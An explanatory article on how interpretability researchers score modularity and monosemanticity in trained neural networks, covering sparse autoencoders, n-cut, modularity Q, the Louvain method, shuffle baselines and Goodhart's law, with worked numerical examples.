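# Measuring modularity and monosemanticity in trained neural networks

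## What the scores are meant to show

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, mostly by studying networks that have already been trained. A smaller line of work changes how networks are trained to try to make them easier to understand. Such a network might divide into modules, have neurons that each represent one thing, or use only a few of its parts for a given task. Researchers compute scores to tell whether the training worked. These scores are a proxy for how well a person can understand the network, which is slow and expensive to measure directly.

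### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps, carried out by units called neurons that are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a simple function to the total to get its activation. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1, no bias, and inputs 0.5 and 0.3 has an activation of 0.7. If the inputs are swapped, the activation is 0.1.

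Training sets the weights by adjusting them all a little at a time, over many examples, to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Some of the scores use only the weights, and others use only the activations.

A network made only of such layers is a multilayer perceptron. Most language models are transformers, which alternate these layers with attention layers that move information between words. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe every layer of a transformer as reading from one shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adding its output to that list.

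### Why a trained network is hard to read

*Decomposing language models into understandable components*, an explainer from the AI company Anthropic, points out that researchers can record, silence or stimulate every neuron in a network and try any input. But they lack a stable meaning for each neuron. The explainer's example is a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older vision model, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

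Neurons like these are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and changing that activation changes the model's behaviour on both. The second condition is causal, which makes their definition stricter than one based only on when a neuron fires.

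The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to compress five concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were present in most inputs, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 90 percent of inputs, the network represented all five, as directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

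Five concepts can fit in two dimensions if their directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on the other two. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A ReLU with a suitable negative bias can remove it, but loses some accuracy. This works less well when two concepts occur in the same input, because their readings add. But if the five concepts occur independently and each is absent 90 percent of the time, two or more coincide on only about 8 percent of inputs. Larger networks have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions *n*, while only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another.

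If the two dimensions are two neurons, each neuron helps represent at least four of the five concepts, however the pentagon is rotated, so either neuron viewed alone will look like a jumble of concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, accordingly says that polysemanticity "is not necessarily a training failure". It may be a good use of limited space, so a network made to stop sharing neurons among concepts may lose something as a result.

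Superposition is a proposed explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons, and in large language models it is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Ablation and sparse autoencoders

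Researchers often study what a part of a network does by removing it and measuring how much performance changes, a method called ablation. The part may be a neuron, a cluster of neurons or a single connection. The calculation still needs a value in its place, so the experimenter substitutes zero, the part's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input.

The value used to replace a neuron's activation can change the result. If the activation hovers around 5 and never comes near 0, setting it to 0 gives later layers a value far from any they received in training. Some of the damage will come from this unfamiliar value rather than from the lost information. Using the neuron's average activation instead avoids much of this problem, but it leaves the neuron's typical contribution in place.

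A part is necessary for a task if the task fails when the part is removed, and sufficient if the task survives when everything else is removed. It is harder to interpret a null result, where removing a part has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, notes that redundant pathways can compensate for an ablation, so a part that did contribute can appear to play no role.

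Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a response to polysemantic neurons. Researchers record a model's activations at one place and train a second network to rewrite them in a more readable form. The second network has an encoder, which turns the list of activations into a much longer list with only a few non-zero entries for any given input, and a decoder, which rebuilds the original activations from those entries. Each entry in the long list is a feature. In the standard version, training minimizes

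‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where *h* is the original list of activations, *ĥ* the rebuilt one, and *z* the list of feature activations. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the feature activations, which pushes most of them towards zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes.

If the model packs concepts together as the toy networks did, each SAE feature should represent roughly one concept, and researchers can score features the same way they score neurons. However, the SAE only approximates the model, and Barez and colleagues warn that such an approximation may contain features that the model does not have.

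### What people hope to find, and what the scores record

Modules are attractive because researchers can study them separately. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) describe the hope of inspecting each module's function and then combining the results to understand the whole network. This works only if the modules are functionally independent, meaning that they do separate jobs and damage to one harms its own task but not the others. Structural modularity means that connections are dense within groups of neurons and weak between them. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) treats functional modularity as something of interest for interpreting a network, in addition to structural modularity.

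Cluster scores measure how cleanly a network's weight graph splits into groups, usually with n-cut or modularity Q. The graph's nodes are neurons, and its edge strengths are the absolute values of the weights. The scores don't use data or activations, so a strong connection from a neuron that never fires counts in full. Taking absolute values also removes the distinction between excitatory and inhibitory connections, and Filan and colleagues' graph leaves out the biases. Two groups with almost no edges between them could still compute the same thing.

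The hope for monosemantic neurons is that each can be labelled with one concept. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is high on the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and where raising or lowering that activation pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Scores for single neurons and features test part of this. They measure how closely activations on a sample of inputs follow one concept, for instance by checking how well a written description predicts when the neuron is active (an explanation score). They don't take account of the connections between neurons, so a neuron can have a perfect label and still have no influence on the output because later layers don't use it. Even a full set of labels would not explain how one concept leads to the next.

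Circuits are an attempt to provide that missing explanation. A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and edges that is enough to perform a given task. The idea goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), which argued that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. People want circuits small enough to check by hand, with a dozen neurons rather than a million. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) reason that if a model is easy to untangle, each of its behaviours should have its own compact circuit.

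Circuit size is the number of nodes or edges in the smallest circuit found that reaches a set loss on a task. It reflects weights, activations and data together, but only for the tasks that somebody chose. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand. In each, the network chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A small circuit may also be hard to understand, and Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

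### Training targets, success criteria and Goodhart's law

Researchers can use a score in two ways. If they optimize the network on it, the score is a training target. If they train on something else and compute the score afterwards to judge the result, it is a success criterion. Filan and colleagues do both with clusterability: they measure n-cut on networks with ordinary training, and in separate experiments they add a penalty closely related to n-cut to the training itself. Gao and colleagues keep the two apart. Their training forces most weights to zero, and circuit size comes in later as the yardstick. (The search for each circuit does minimize its size, but it leaves the weights alone.)

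Researchers can optimize a score without using it in training. If they train fifty networks and publish the one with the best score, they have optimized that score by selection.

Optimizing a stand-in for a goal can break the link between the two. A target for English ambulance services is an example. From the late 1990s they were expected to reach 75 percent of the most urgent calls within 8 minutes, because fast arrival saves lives. From 2002 the government ranked the services publicly, with this target among the key measures, and chief executives could lose their jobs over a bad result. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that staff in about a third of the services "corrected" recorded times, which improved the results on paper without getting ambulances to patients any sooner. In some cases they did this so heavily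 that the records had a spike at exactly 8 minutes. Response times also improved by more than the corrections could explain, so the target did some good while becoming less reliable as a measure.

This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. Its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong as a general statement. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the gap between the two, and ask what happens to G among cases with ever higher M. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves, and G has three times the variance of ξ, then at high scores each extra point of M comes with about three quarters of a point of G on average. In this case, which they call benign, G keeps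 improving as M rises, although M hardly helps to tell better from worse among the top scorers.

The problem is worse when the gap ξ has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. A very high score then probably comes from a large gap and provides little information about the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. It is hard to know in advance which form applies to n-cut or circuit size because, as Majka and El-Mhamdi note, one can observe neither the goal nor the gap in practice.

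### Three questions to ask of any score

A raw score needs a baseline for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several interpretability methods that give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis picked out brain regions that seemed to respond. Comparison with an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the architecture alone. Comparison with a copy of the trained network whose weights have been shuffled shows how much comes from the mix of large and small weights, regardless of their arrangement.

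*What independent test supports it?* The test should use evidence that did not go into the score. For a cluster score, one can ablate a cluster and see which tasks the network does worse on. For a neuron with a description, one can change its activation and check whether the output shifts as the description implies. For a circuit, one can ablate it inside the full network, or try inputs that were not used to find it. These all test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation or circuit reflects what the full network does. Barez and colleagues complain that current practice puts more weight on how understandable an explanation is, and so favors persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

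*How can someone, or some training process, game it?* Gaming means raising a score without raising the property it stands for, whether or not anyone intends to. The SAE formula above has such a loophole. Halving every feature activation and doubling the decoder's weights leaves the rebuilt activations unchanged and halves the penalty, but doesn't switch off any features. Ordinary training will do this unless something prevents it. The usual remedy is to fix the length of the decoder's weight vectors, which closes this loophole but doesn't prevent other kinds of gaming.

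## Turning a network into a graph and scoring its clusters

To measure how clusterable a network is, Filan and colleagues first turn it into a weight graph. They then use spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing graphs, to look for groups of neurons with little edge weight between the groups, and report the n-cut of the resulting division. Other researchers have changed almost every step, so "clusterability" can refer to quite different numbers in different papers.

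### From weights to a graph

The nodes of a multilayer perceptron's weight graph are its neurons, including the input pixels and the outputs. Edges connect only neurons in adjacent layers, and the strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons. Most of the perceptrons that Filan and colleagues studied take images of 28 by 28 pixels and have four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and ten outputs, which makes 1,818 nodes and just under 400,000 edges. In many experiments they pruned the network, removing weights during extra training until 90 percent were zero. They left a neuron out of the graph if it lost all its connections.

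Convolutional networks, a common design for images, need a different rule because they reuse the same weights across the image. Each layer consists of channels, and a channel is a grid of neurons that all apply the same small filter at different positions. Filan and colleagues make each channel one node. A channel's filter has a separate two-dimensional slice of weights, often 3 by 3, for each channel in the previous layer. The strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding slice (its L1 norm). They also tried the square root of the sum of squares, with similar results. They leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

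Many convolutional networks also have batch normalization between layers, which divides each channel's values by a running estimate of their standard deviation and multiplies them by a learned factor γ. If this doubles a channel's values, a weight of 1 into that channel has the same effect as a weight of 2 into an unscaled channel, so the graph should treat the two weights alike. Filan and colleagues therefore apply the same scaling to the weights into each channel.

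### The normalized cut

The degree of a node is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a cluster, vol(X), is the sum of its nodes' degrees. Write W(X, X̄) for the total strength of the edges that run from cluster X to the rest of the graph. For a division into *k* clusters,

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

As an example, a six-neuron network has inputs x1 and x2, hidden neurons h1 and h2, and outputs y1 and y2. The connections x1–h1 and x2–h2 have weight 2, all four connections from hidden neurons to outputs have weight 1, and there are no others. Each hidden neuron then has degree 4, and every other neuron has degree 2. If one cluster contains x1, h1 and y1 and the other contains x2, h2 and y2, each cluster has a volume of 8. Two edges of weight 1 (h1–y2 and h2–y1) cross between the clusters. Their total weight is 2/8 of each cluster's volume, so the n-cut is 0.25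 + 0.25 = 0.5.

Dividing by volume discourages tiny clusters. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that minimizing the cut edge weight alone often separates a single node from the rest. In the six-neuron network, splitting off x1 cuts an edge weight of 2, the same as the balanced division. But this cuts all of x1's edge weight, so the n-cut is 2/2 + 2/14, or about 1.14.

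A few small groups of neurons can still produce a nearly perfect n-cut if they are almost disconnected from the rest of the network. This sometimes happened when Filan and colleagues trained with L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. They felt that these near-zero n-cuts did not reflect the bulk of the network, so they retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. Their judgement about those networks was probably fair, but it means that the L2 results come from selected runs.

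The n-cut divided by *k*, the number of clusters, is the probability that a randomly chosen edge leads out of its cluster. To choose the edge, we pick a cluster at random, then pick one of the edge ends in it with probability proportional to the edge's weight. An edge inside the cluster has both ends there, so it counts twice. In the six-neuron network, the probability is 0.25. Before training, Filan and colleagues' perceptrons have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 with 12 clusters, so the probability is about 86 percent. Twelve clusters of equal volume, chosen without looking at the connections, would give about 92 percent. They trained some perceptrons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with dropout, which silences random neurons during training. After pruning, these averaged 8.35, or 70 percent, so most of the edge weight still crosses cluster boundaries.

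Some papers, including von Luxburg's, multiply the sum by one half so that each edge between clusters counts only once. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, uses this version. The six-neuron division then has an n-cut of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The factor doesn't change which division is best, but it matters when comparing n-cuts across papers.

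*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of Filan and colleagues' paper, points out that multiplying all of a network's weights by the same number leaves the n-cut unchanged. But rescaling the weights of individual neurons can change it, even when the network's outputs stay the same.

### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest possible n-cut is NP-hard, so for networks of any size researchers settle for an approximation. Spectral clustering starts from the matrix *A* of edge strengths and the diagonal matrix *D* of node degrees, and forms

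L = D − A  and  L_norm = D⁻¹L

The second matrix is the normalized Laplacian. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a number *fᵢ* to every node *i*, and the matching eigenvalue equals

Σ Aᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² / Σ dᵢfᵢ²

where the sum on top runs over all edges and *dᵢ* is the degree of node *i*. The eigenvalue is small when strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. If the graph consisted of *k* pieces with no edges between them, *k* eigenvalues would be exactly zero, and one could choose eigenvectors that simply mark which piece each node is in. With weak edges between the pieces, the eigenvectors still come close to doing this.

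The algorithm uses the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates, so each neuron becomes a point in *k*-dimensional space. It then runs k-means, which places *k* centres among the points and alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points, until nothing changes. The last step is to compute the n-cut of the resulting clusters.

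In the six-neuron network with *k* = 2, the first eigenvector is constant and carries no information. The second has an eigenvalue of about 0.29 and these entries:

| x1 | h1 | y1 | y2 | h2 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |

This separates the two input pathways correctly. But the outputs have identical coordinates, so k-means has to put them in the same cluster. The algorithm returns {x1, h1} and {x2, h2, y1, y2}, or the mirror image. The n-cut of that division is 2/6 + 2/10, or about 0.53, slightly worse than the achievable 0.5.

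Filan and colleagues define a network's n-cut as the n-cut of the division the algorithm returns. A high value can mean that the network has no good clusters or that the algorithm failed to find them. The gap was small in this example, but von Luxburg warns that the method does not guarantee the quality of its solution. She describes a family of ladder-shaped graphs in which the best division always cuts two edges, while a closely related algorithm cuts more edges as the ladder gets longer. K-means adds some instability because it starts from random positions. Filan and colleagues found the clustering less stable for large networks trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, and raised the number of random starts from 10 to 100.

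### Modularity Q and the Louvain method

Someone has to choose *k* before computing an n-cut. Modularity Q, the usual score in network science, allows comparisons between divisions with different numbers of clusters. If *m* is the total strength of all edges and *cᵢ* is the cluster of node *i*, then

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

where δ is 1 if the two nodes are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. The term *dᵢdⱼ*/2*m* is the edge strength one would expect between nodes *i* and *j* if edges fell at random while every node kept its degree. In the six-neuron network, the clusters {x1, h1, y1} and {x2, h2, y2} contain 6 of the 8 units of edge weight, or 0.75. Each cluster has half of the total volume, so the share expected at random is ½² + ½² = 0.5, and Q is 0.25. Putting all six neurons in one cluster gives a Q of 0.

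The two scores are close relatives. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) cites a proof that n-cut is equivalent to a version of Q in which each cluster's contribution is divided by the cluster's total degree. When all clusters have the same volume the relation is simple:

Q = (1 − 1/k) − n-cut/k

The first term is the share of edge weight that would run between clusters if edges were placed at random, and the second is the share that does. For the six-neuron network, the difference is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

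*Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced the Louvain method, now the most popular way to search for a high Q. The method starts with every node in its own cluster, then goes through the nodes one at a time and moves each to whichever neighbouring cluster raises Q the most, leaving it in place if no move helps. Once no single move raises Q, it merges each cluster into one node, adds up the edges between clusters, and repeats the process on this smaller graph. It stops when Q no longer rises, and the clusters it has at that point determine the number of clusters reported. The result depends on the order in which it visits the nodes, although Blondel and colleagues' first tests suggested that the order had little effect on the final Q.

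On the six-neuron network, if the method takes the inputs first, x1 joins h1 and x2 joins h2. Adding output y1 to either pair raises Q by the same amount. Once y1 has joined one pair, adding y2 raises Q only if it joins the other. Merging the two clusters would reduce Q to 0, so the method stops with two clusters and a Q of 0.25, the highest possible. Swapping y1 and y2 gives the same Q and n-cut, because all the weights into the outputs are equal and nothing in the graph ties either output to a particular cluster.

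### Why Q fits layered networks badly

The random baseline in Q spreads the expected edge weight over all pairs of nodes. In a multilayer perceptron, most of those pairs can never have an edge because the two nodes are in the same layer or in non-adjacent layers. In the six-neuron network, half of the expected weight inside each cluster falls on pairs that cannot have an edge, such as x1 with y1 or a neuron with itself.

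This can change which clusters look best. Suppose a network has two unconnected halves, each with an input layer, four hidden layers and an output layer, and all five sets of weights have the same total strength. Dividing the network into its two halves gives a Q of 0.5. Cutting each half again, through its middle set of weights, produces four pieces that contain 80 percent of the edge weight. The baseline expects 25 percent, so Q rises to 0.55. Anyone maximizing Q would therefore split two independent modules into early and late parts.

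With a baseline that allows edges only between adjacent layers, the two halves instead score higher, at 0.5 compared with 0.4 for the four pieces. *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (Barber, 2007) derives such a baseline for networks whose nodes form two groups with edges only between the groups, as two adjacent layers do. The textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) gives the same reason for using one, which is that pairs that cannot have an edge would otherwise contribute negatively to Q and spoil the estimate.

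Q can also miss small clusters, even very clear ones. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, found that the risk is highest for clusters with around √(2L) internal links or fewer, where *L* is the number of links in the whole network. The standard example is a ring of 30 groups of five nodes. Every node is linked to all the others in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. Treating each group as a cluster gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into pairs raises it to 0.888. Fortunato's review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) explains that when two clusters are small relative to the network, the expected number of links between them is below one (0.73 in the ring), so even a single link counts as a stronger connection than expected. A perceptron of the size that Filan and colleagues used has about 40,000 connections after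 pruning, so the clusters most at risk would be those with roughly 280 internal connections or fewer. This is only a rough guide, since the rule is for links of equal strength.

The usual remedy is a resolution parameter γ (unrelated to the one in batch normalization) that multiplies the baseline term in Q. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026), a study of attention heads in language models, uses this version with the Louvain method. A larger γ gives more and smaller clusters, so the researcher still influences their number, though less directly than by setting *k*. Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte acknowledge in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks: 15 years later* (2023) that maximizing Q also produces clusters in random graphs. A positive Q is therefore weak evidence of modularity without a comparison to shuffled networks.

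### Adapting the Louvain method to neural networks

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* reports these problems in practice. The researchers used reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to train small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to steer an agent through simple grid worlds. They placed the neurons on a two-dimensional map and added a penalty on long connections, which led the networks to form modules visible to the eye. The standard Louvain method often cut these modules into pieces that did not reach from input to output. The inputs also caused problems because each one feeds many neurons, and the dense region around the input layer can form a high-Q cluster of its own.

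Their solution keeps the ordinary Q and repairs the clusters afterwards. They run the Louvain method without the input neurons, then assign each input to the cluster it connects to most strongly. Next, they merge neighbouring clusters as long as this raises the sum of two other scores.

The first score, isolation, is the weight inside a cluster divided by the sum of that weight and the weight crossing the cluster's boundary. The isolation of a whole division is the average over its clusters. In the six-neuron network it is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. This is lower than 1 − n-cut/*k*, which is 0.75, because the volume in n-cut counts each internal edge twice. A single cluster containing everything would have perfect isolation, so the researchers set the score to 0 in that case.

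The second score, correlation alignment, is an attempt to check structural clusters against functional ones as part of the clustering procedure. The researchers record every neuron's activation while the agent acts, compute the correlation between each pair of neurons, and run the Louvain method on the graph of correlations as well. Correlation alignment is the adjusted Rand index between the structural clusters and the correlation clusters, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

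The merging step raised average isolation by 16.8 percent and alignment by 33.7 percent compared with the standard method. These gains are weak evidence that the new clusters are better, since the algorithm merges clusters only when doing so raises the sum of the same two scores. The paper's interventions are more convincing. In a three-dimensional grid world, disabling one module by setting all its parameters to −50 reduced forward and backward moves by 83 percent. In another network, disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95 percent. The separation was less clean in a network trained with a weaker penalty, where disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91 percent but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42 percent.

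### A score for one weight matrix at a time

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, wanted a score that they could add directly to the training loss. They take a single weight matrix, divide its input neurons and its output neurons into *k* groups each, and pair the groups up into *k* modules. Their clusterability measure is

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs i, j in the same module) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs)

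Unlike n-cut, C is higher for more clusterable networks, and it is 1 when no weights cross between modules. Squaring the weights makes large ones count for more, so a weight of 2 between modules counts as much as four weights of 1. Golechha and colleagues say they prefer C to Q partly because Q assumes every edge is either present or absent, but the formula for Q that Blondel and colleagues use also works for weighted edges.

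In the six-neuron network, C is 1 for the weights between inputs and hidden neurons, which means that layer is perfectly modular. C is 0.5 for the weights between hidden neurons and outputs, which is the chance level for two modules. The n-cut of 0.5 and the Q of 0.25 don't reveal this difference between the layers.

Golechha and colleagues look for modules in a network with ordinary training by adapting spectral clustering to a single matrix. They normalize the matrix by its row and column totals, compute its singular vectors (the counterpart of eigenvectors when rows and columns stand for different neurons), and use k-means to cluster the inputs and outputs separately. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, C was 0.60 with two modules, 0.24 with four and 0.12 with eight. They compare these scores with a random baseline of 1/*k* for *k* modules (0.5, 0.25 and 0.125) and conclude that the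 model is not modular.

There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, the baseline of 1/*k* is right only for modules of equal size, and C lacks n-cut's division by volume, which discourages uneven ones. A random split that puts 72 percent of the inputs and outputs in one module and 28 percent in the other would also give a C of about 0.60. Second, separate runs of k-means number their groups arbitrarily, and the published algorithm does not match input groups to output groups. If the code doesn't either, C would be low even in a modular network, because it would compare the wrong groups. Neither problem arises in the training experiments, which use modules of equal size that are fixed in advance.

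### Choosing the edges, the scope and the number of clusters

Hod and colleagues build graphs from activations as well as weights. In the activation graphs, the edge between two neurons is the square of their Spearman correlation (a correlation between ranks) over a set of images, so any two neurons can share an edge, including two in the same layer. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) likewise computes Q on the similarity between neurons instead of the weights. Squaring removes the sign of a correlation, so two neurons with strongly opposed activations have a strong edge in Hod and colleagues' graph. *Transformer Connectomics* sets negative correlations to zero because the Louvain method requires non-negative edges, so two such attention heads would have no edge.

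A graph of correlations depends on the data, and its clusters are neurons that are active together. This may be because they exchange information, or only because they respond to the same inputs. Hod and colleagues note that their clustering probably groups neurons that duplicate each other, and that this is more likely with correlations than with weights. The weakness of a weight graph is that it takes no account of the data. Both kinds of graph are also subject to a warning in *Clustering units in neural networks* that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from what engineers mean by a modular system.

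Researchers can cluster the whole network at once or each layer separately. Hod and colleagues try both, and for single layers they use the connections to the layers on either side. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) groups a layer's neurons by how similar their inputs are, after rescaling each neuron's incoming weights to the same length so that neurons with large weights do not dominate. Clustering by layer cannot produce clusters that merely separate early layers from late ones, but it does not show whether a group in one layer passes its output to a matching group in the next, as a module running through the network would need to.

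The number of clusters affects the results more clearly than any other choice. The 2020 version of Filan and colleagues' paper used 4 clusters, the 2021 version used 12, and Hod and colleagues used 16, or 32 for ImageNet networks. The table gives Filan and colleagues' results for pruned MNIST perceptrons trained without dropout. The last column gives the number of networks whose n-cut was lower than that of every copy with shuffled weights.

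| Clusters (*k*) | Mean n-cut | n-cut / *k* | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.17 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 0.50 | 7 of 10 |
| 7 | 4.556 | 0.65 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 7.137 | 0.71 | 10 of 10 |
| 12 | 8.880 | 0.74 | 5 of 5 |

The test for 12 clusters used 50 shuffles per network, and the others used 320. N-cuts for different *k* are not comparable, even after dividing by *k*, because more edges have to cross a boundary when there are more clusters.

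With two clusters, no network did better than its shuffled copies, even with dropout or on a second dataset of clothing images. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold for any *k* that is not too small, but they don't explain the exception. A likely reason is that dividing a layered network by depth gives the lowest n-cut for two clusters. If every connection in an unpruned perceptron of this shape had the same strength, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34, very close to the 0.333 in the table. Shuffling the weights within each layer does not change the n-cut of this division, so the trained network has no advantage over its shuffled copies. The perceptrons have six layers of neurons, counting inputs and outputs, so with seven or more clusters the algorithm has to split at least one layer, and the arrangement of weights within layers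 starts to affect the n-cut.

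## Comparing a cluster score with shuffled and random networks

A low n-cut, like a high Q, can occur in a random graph, because some groups of nodes happen to share more edges than average and a clustering algorithm searches for those groups. A raw n-cut therefore does not show that training has organized a network into clusters. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo argued in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that any test of significance has to allow for these chance groupings.

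Sparse graphs have more of this accidental structure. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reviews proofs that the highest Q of a large random graph is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the average number of links per node. Deleting 90 percent of the links at random would therefore roughly triple the highest Q. Uneven weights have a similar effect, since a graph with a few strong links and many very weak ones behaves much like a sparse graph.

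The algorithm's division should be compared with the best division the algorithm can find in a random graph. Random divisions of the same graph are not a useful baseline. McDiarmid and Skerman point out that a random division has an expected Q below zero, so almost anything an algorithm finds will look significant beside it.

### The shuffle test

Filan and colleagues make their random graphs from the trained network. They shuffle the weights within each layer's weight matrix, run the same clustering algorithm on the result, and record its n-cut, repeating this 50 times per network. Each shuffled copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, including the zeros, but in random places. For convolutional networks, they instead shuffle the strengths of the edges between channels.

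They then report a one-sided p-value and a Z-score. The p-value is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of shuffled copies and *r* is how many of them have an n-cut as low as the trained network's or lower. With 50 copies, it cannot go below 1/51, or just under 0.02. The Z-score is the number of standard deviations between the trained network's n-cut and the average n-cut of its shuffled copies. Absolute clusterability refers to the n-cut alone, and relative clusterability refers to how it compares with the n-cuts of the shuffled copies.

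Pruned MNIST perceptrons trained with dropout have an average n-cut of 8.35, while their shuffles average 9.25. Without dropout, the figures are 8.88 and 9.18. In both cases all five networks scored lower than all 50 of their shuffles, so the p-values are identical even though the gap is three times as large with dropout. Even with dropout the gap is small, equivalent to a 70 percent rather than a 77 percent chance that an edge leaves its cluster. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes such networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

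A Z-score depends on how much the shuffles vary, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap between a network's score and the shuffled average. Among the ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 scores 4.125 and its shuffles average 4.185. That difference is only 1.4 percent, but it equals about 60 standard deviations because the shuffles vary so little. For ResNet-18, the difference is 7 percent but only about 2 standard deviations.

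The shuffles also help separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of how the weights are arranged. Pruning lowers the average n-cut of MNIST perceptrons trained without dropout from 10.02 to 8.88, but the average for their shuffles also falls, from 10.17 to 9.18. So about 87 percent of the drop would have occurred even with the weights in random places.

Some neurons in a trained network have much more total weight than others, and shuffling removes most of these differences. The baseline in Q keeps every node's degree, but shuffling does not, so part of the gap between the trained and shuffled networks' scores could come from differences in total weight rather than from clusters.

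### Shuffling only the weights that survive pruning

The connections left after pruning might form clusters whatever their strengths. To check this, Filan and colleagues also ran a stricter test that shuffles only the non-zero weights, so every surviving connection stays in place and only its strength changes. They conclude from some representative networks that trained networks are more clusterable than you would expect from their pattern of connections alone.

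The results for individual networks in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which used 4 clusters and 320 shuffles, are more mixed. Each row of the table gives averages over ten pruned perceptrons. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

| Training | N-cut | Full shuffles | Non-zero shuffles | Below all full shuffles | Below all non-zero shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
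| MNIST | 2.000 | 2.042 | 2.068 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST, dropout | 1.840 | 2.037 | 1.905 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.880 | 1.993 | 1.943 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 1.726 | 2.015 | 1.794 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With dropout, roughly 70 percent of the gap in cluster score between the networks and their full shuffles comes from which connections survive, and the rest comes from the connections' strengths. On MNIST without dropout, the surviving connections are slightly less clusterable than random ones, but the arrangement of their strengths raises clusterability by more than enough to offset this.

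The ten Fashion-MNIST networks without dropout pass the ordinary test perfectly, but none of them beats all of its non-zero shuffles. All ten score below the average of those shuffles, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.25, so there may be a small effect. The ordinary test alone would have made an effect seem much more certain.

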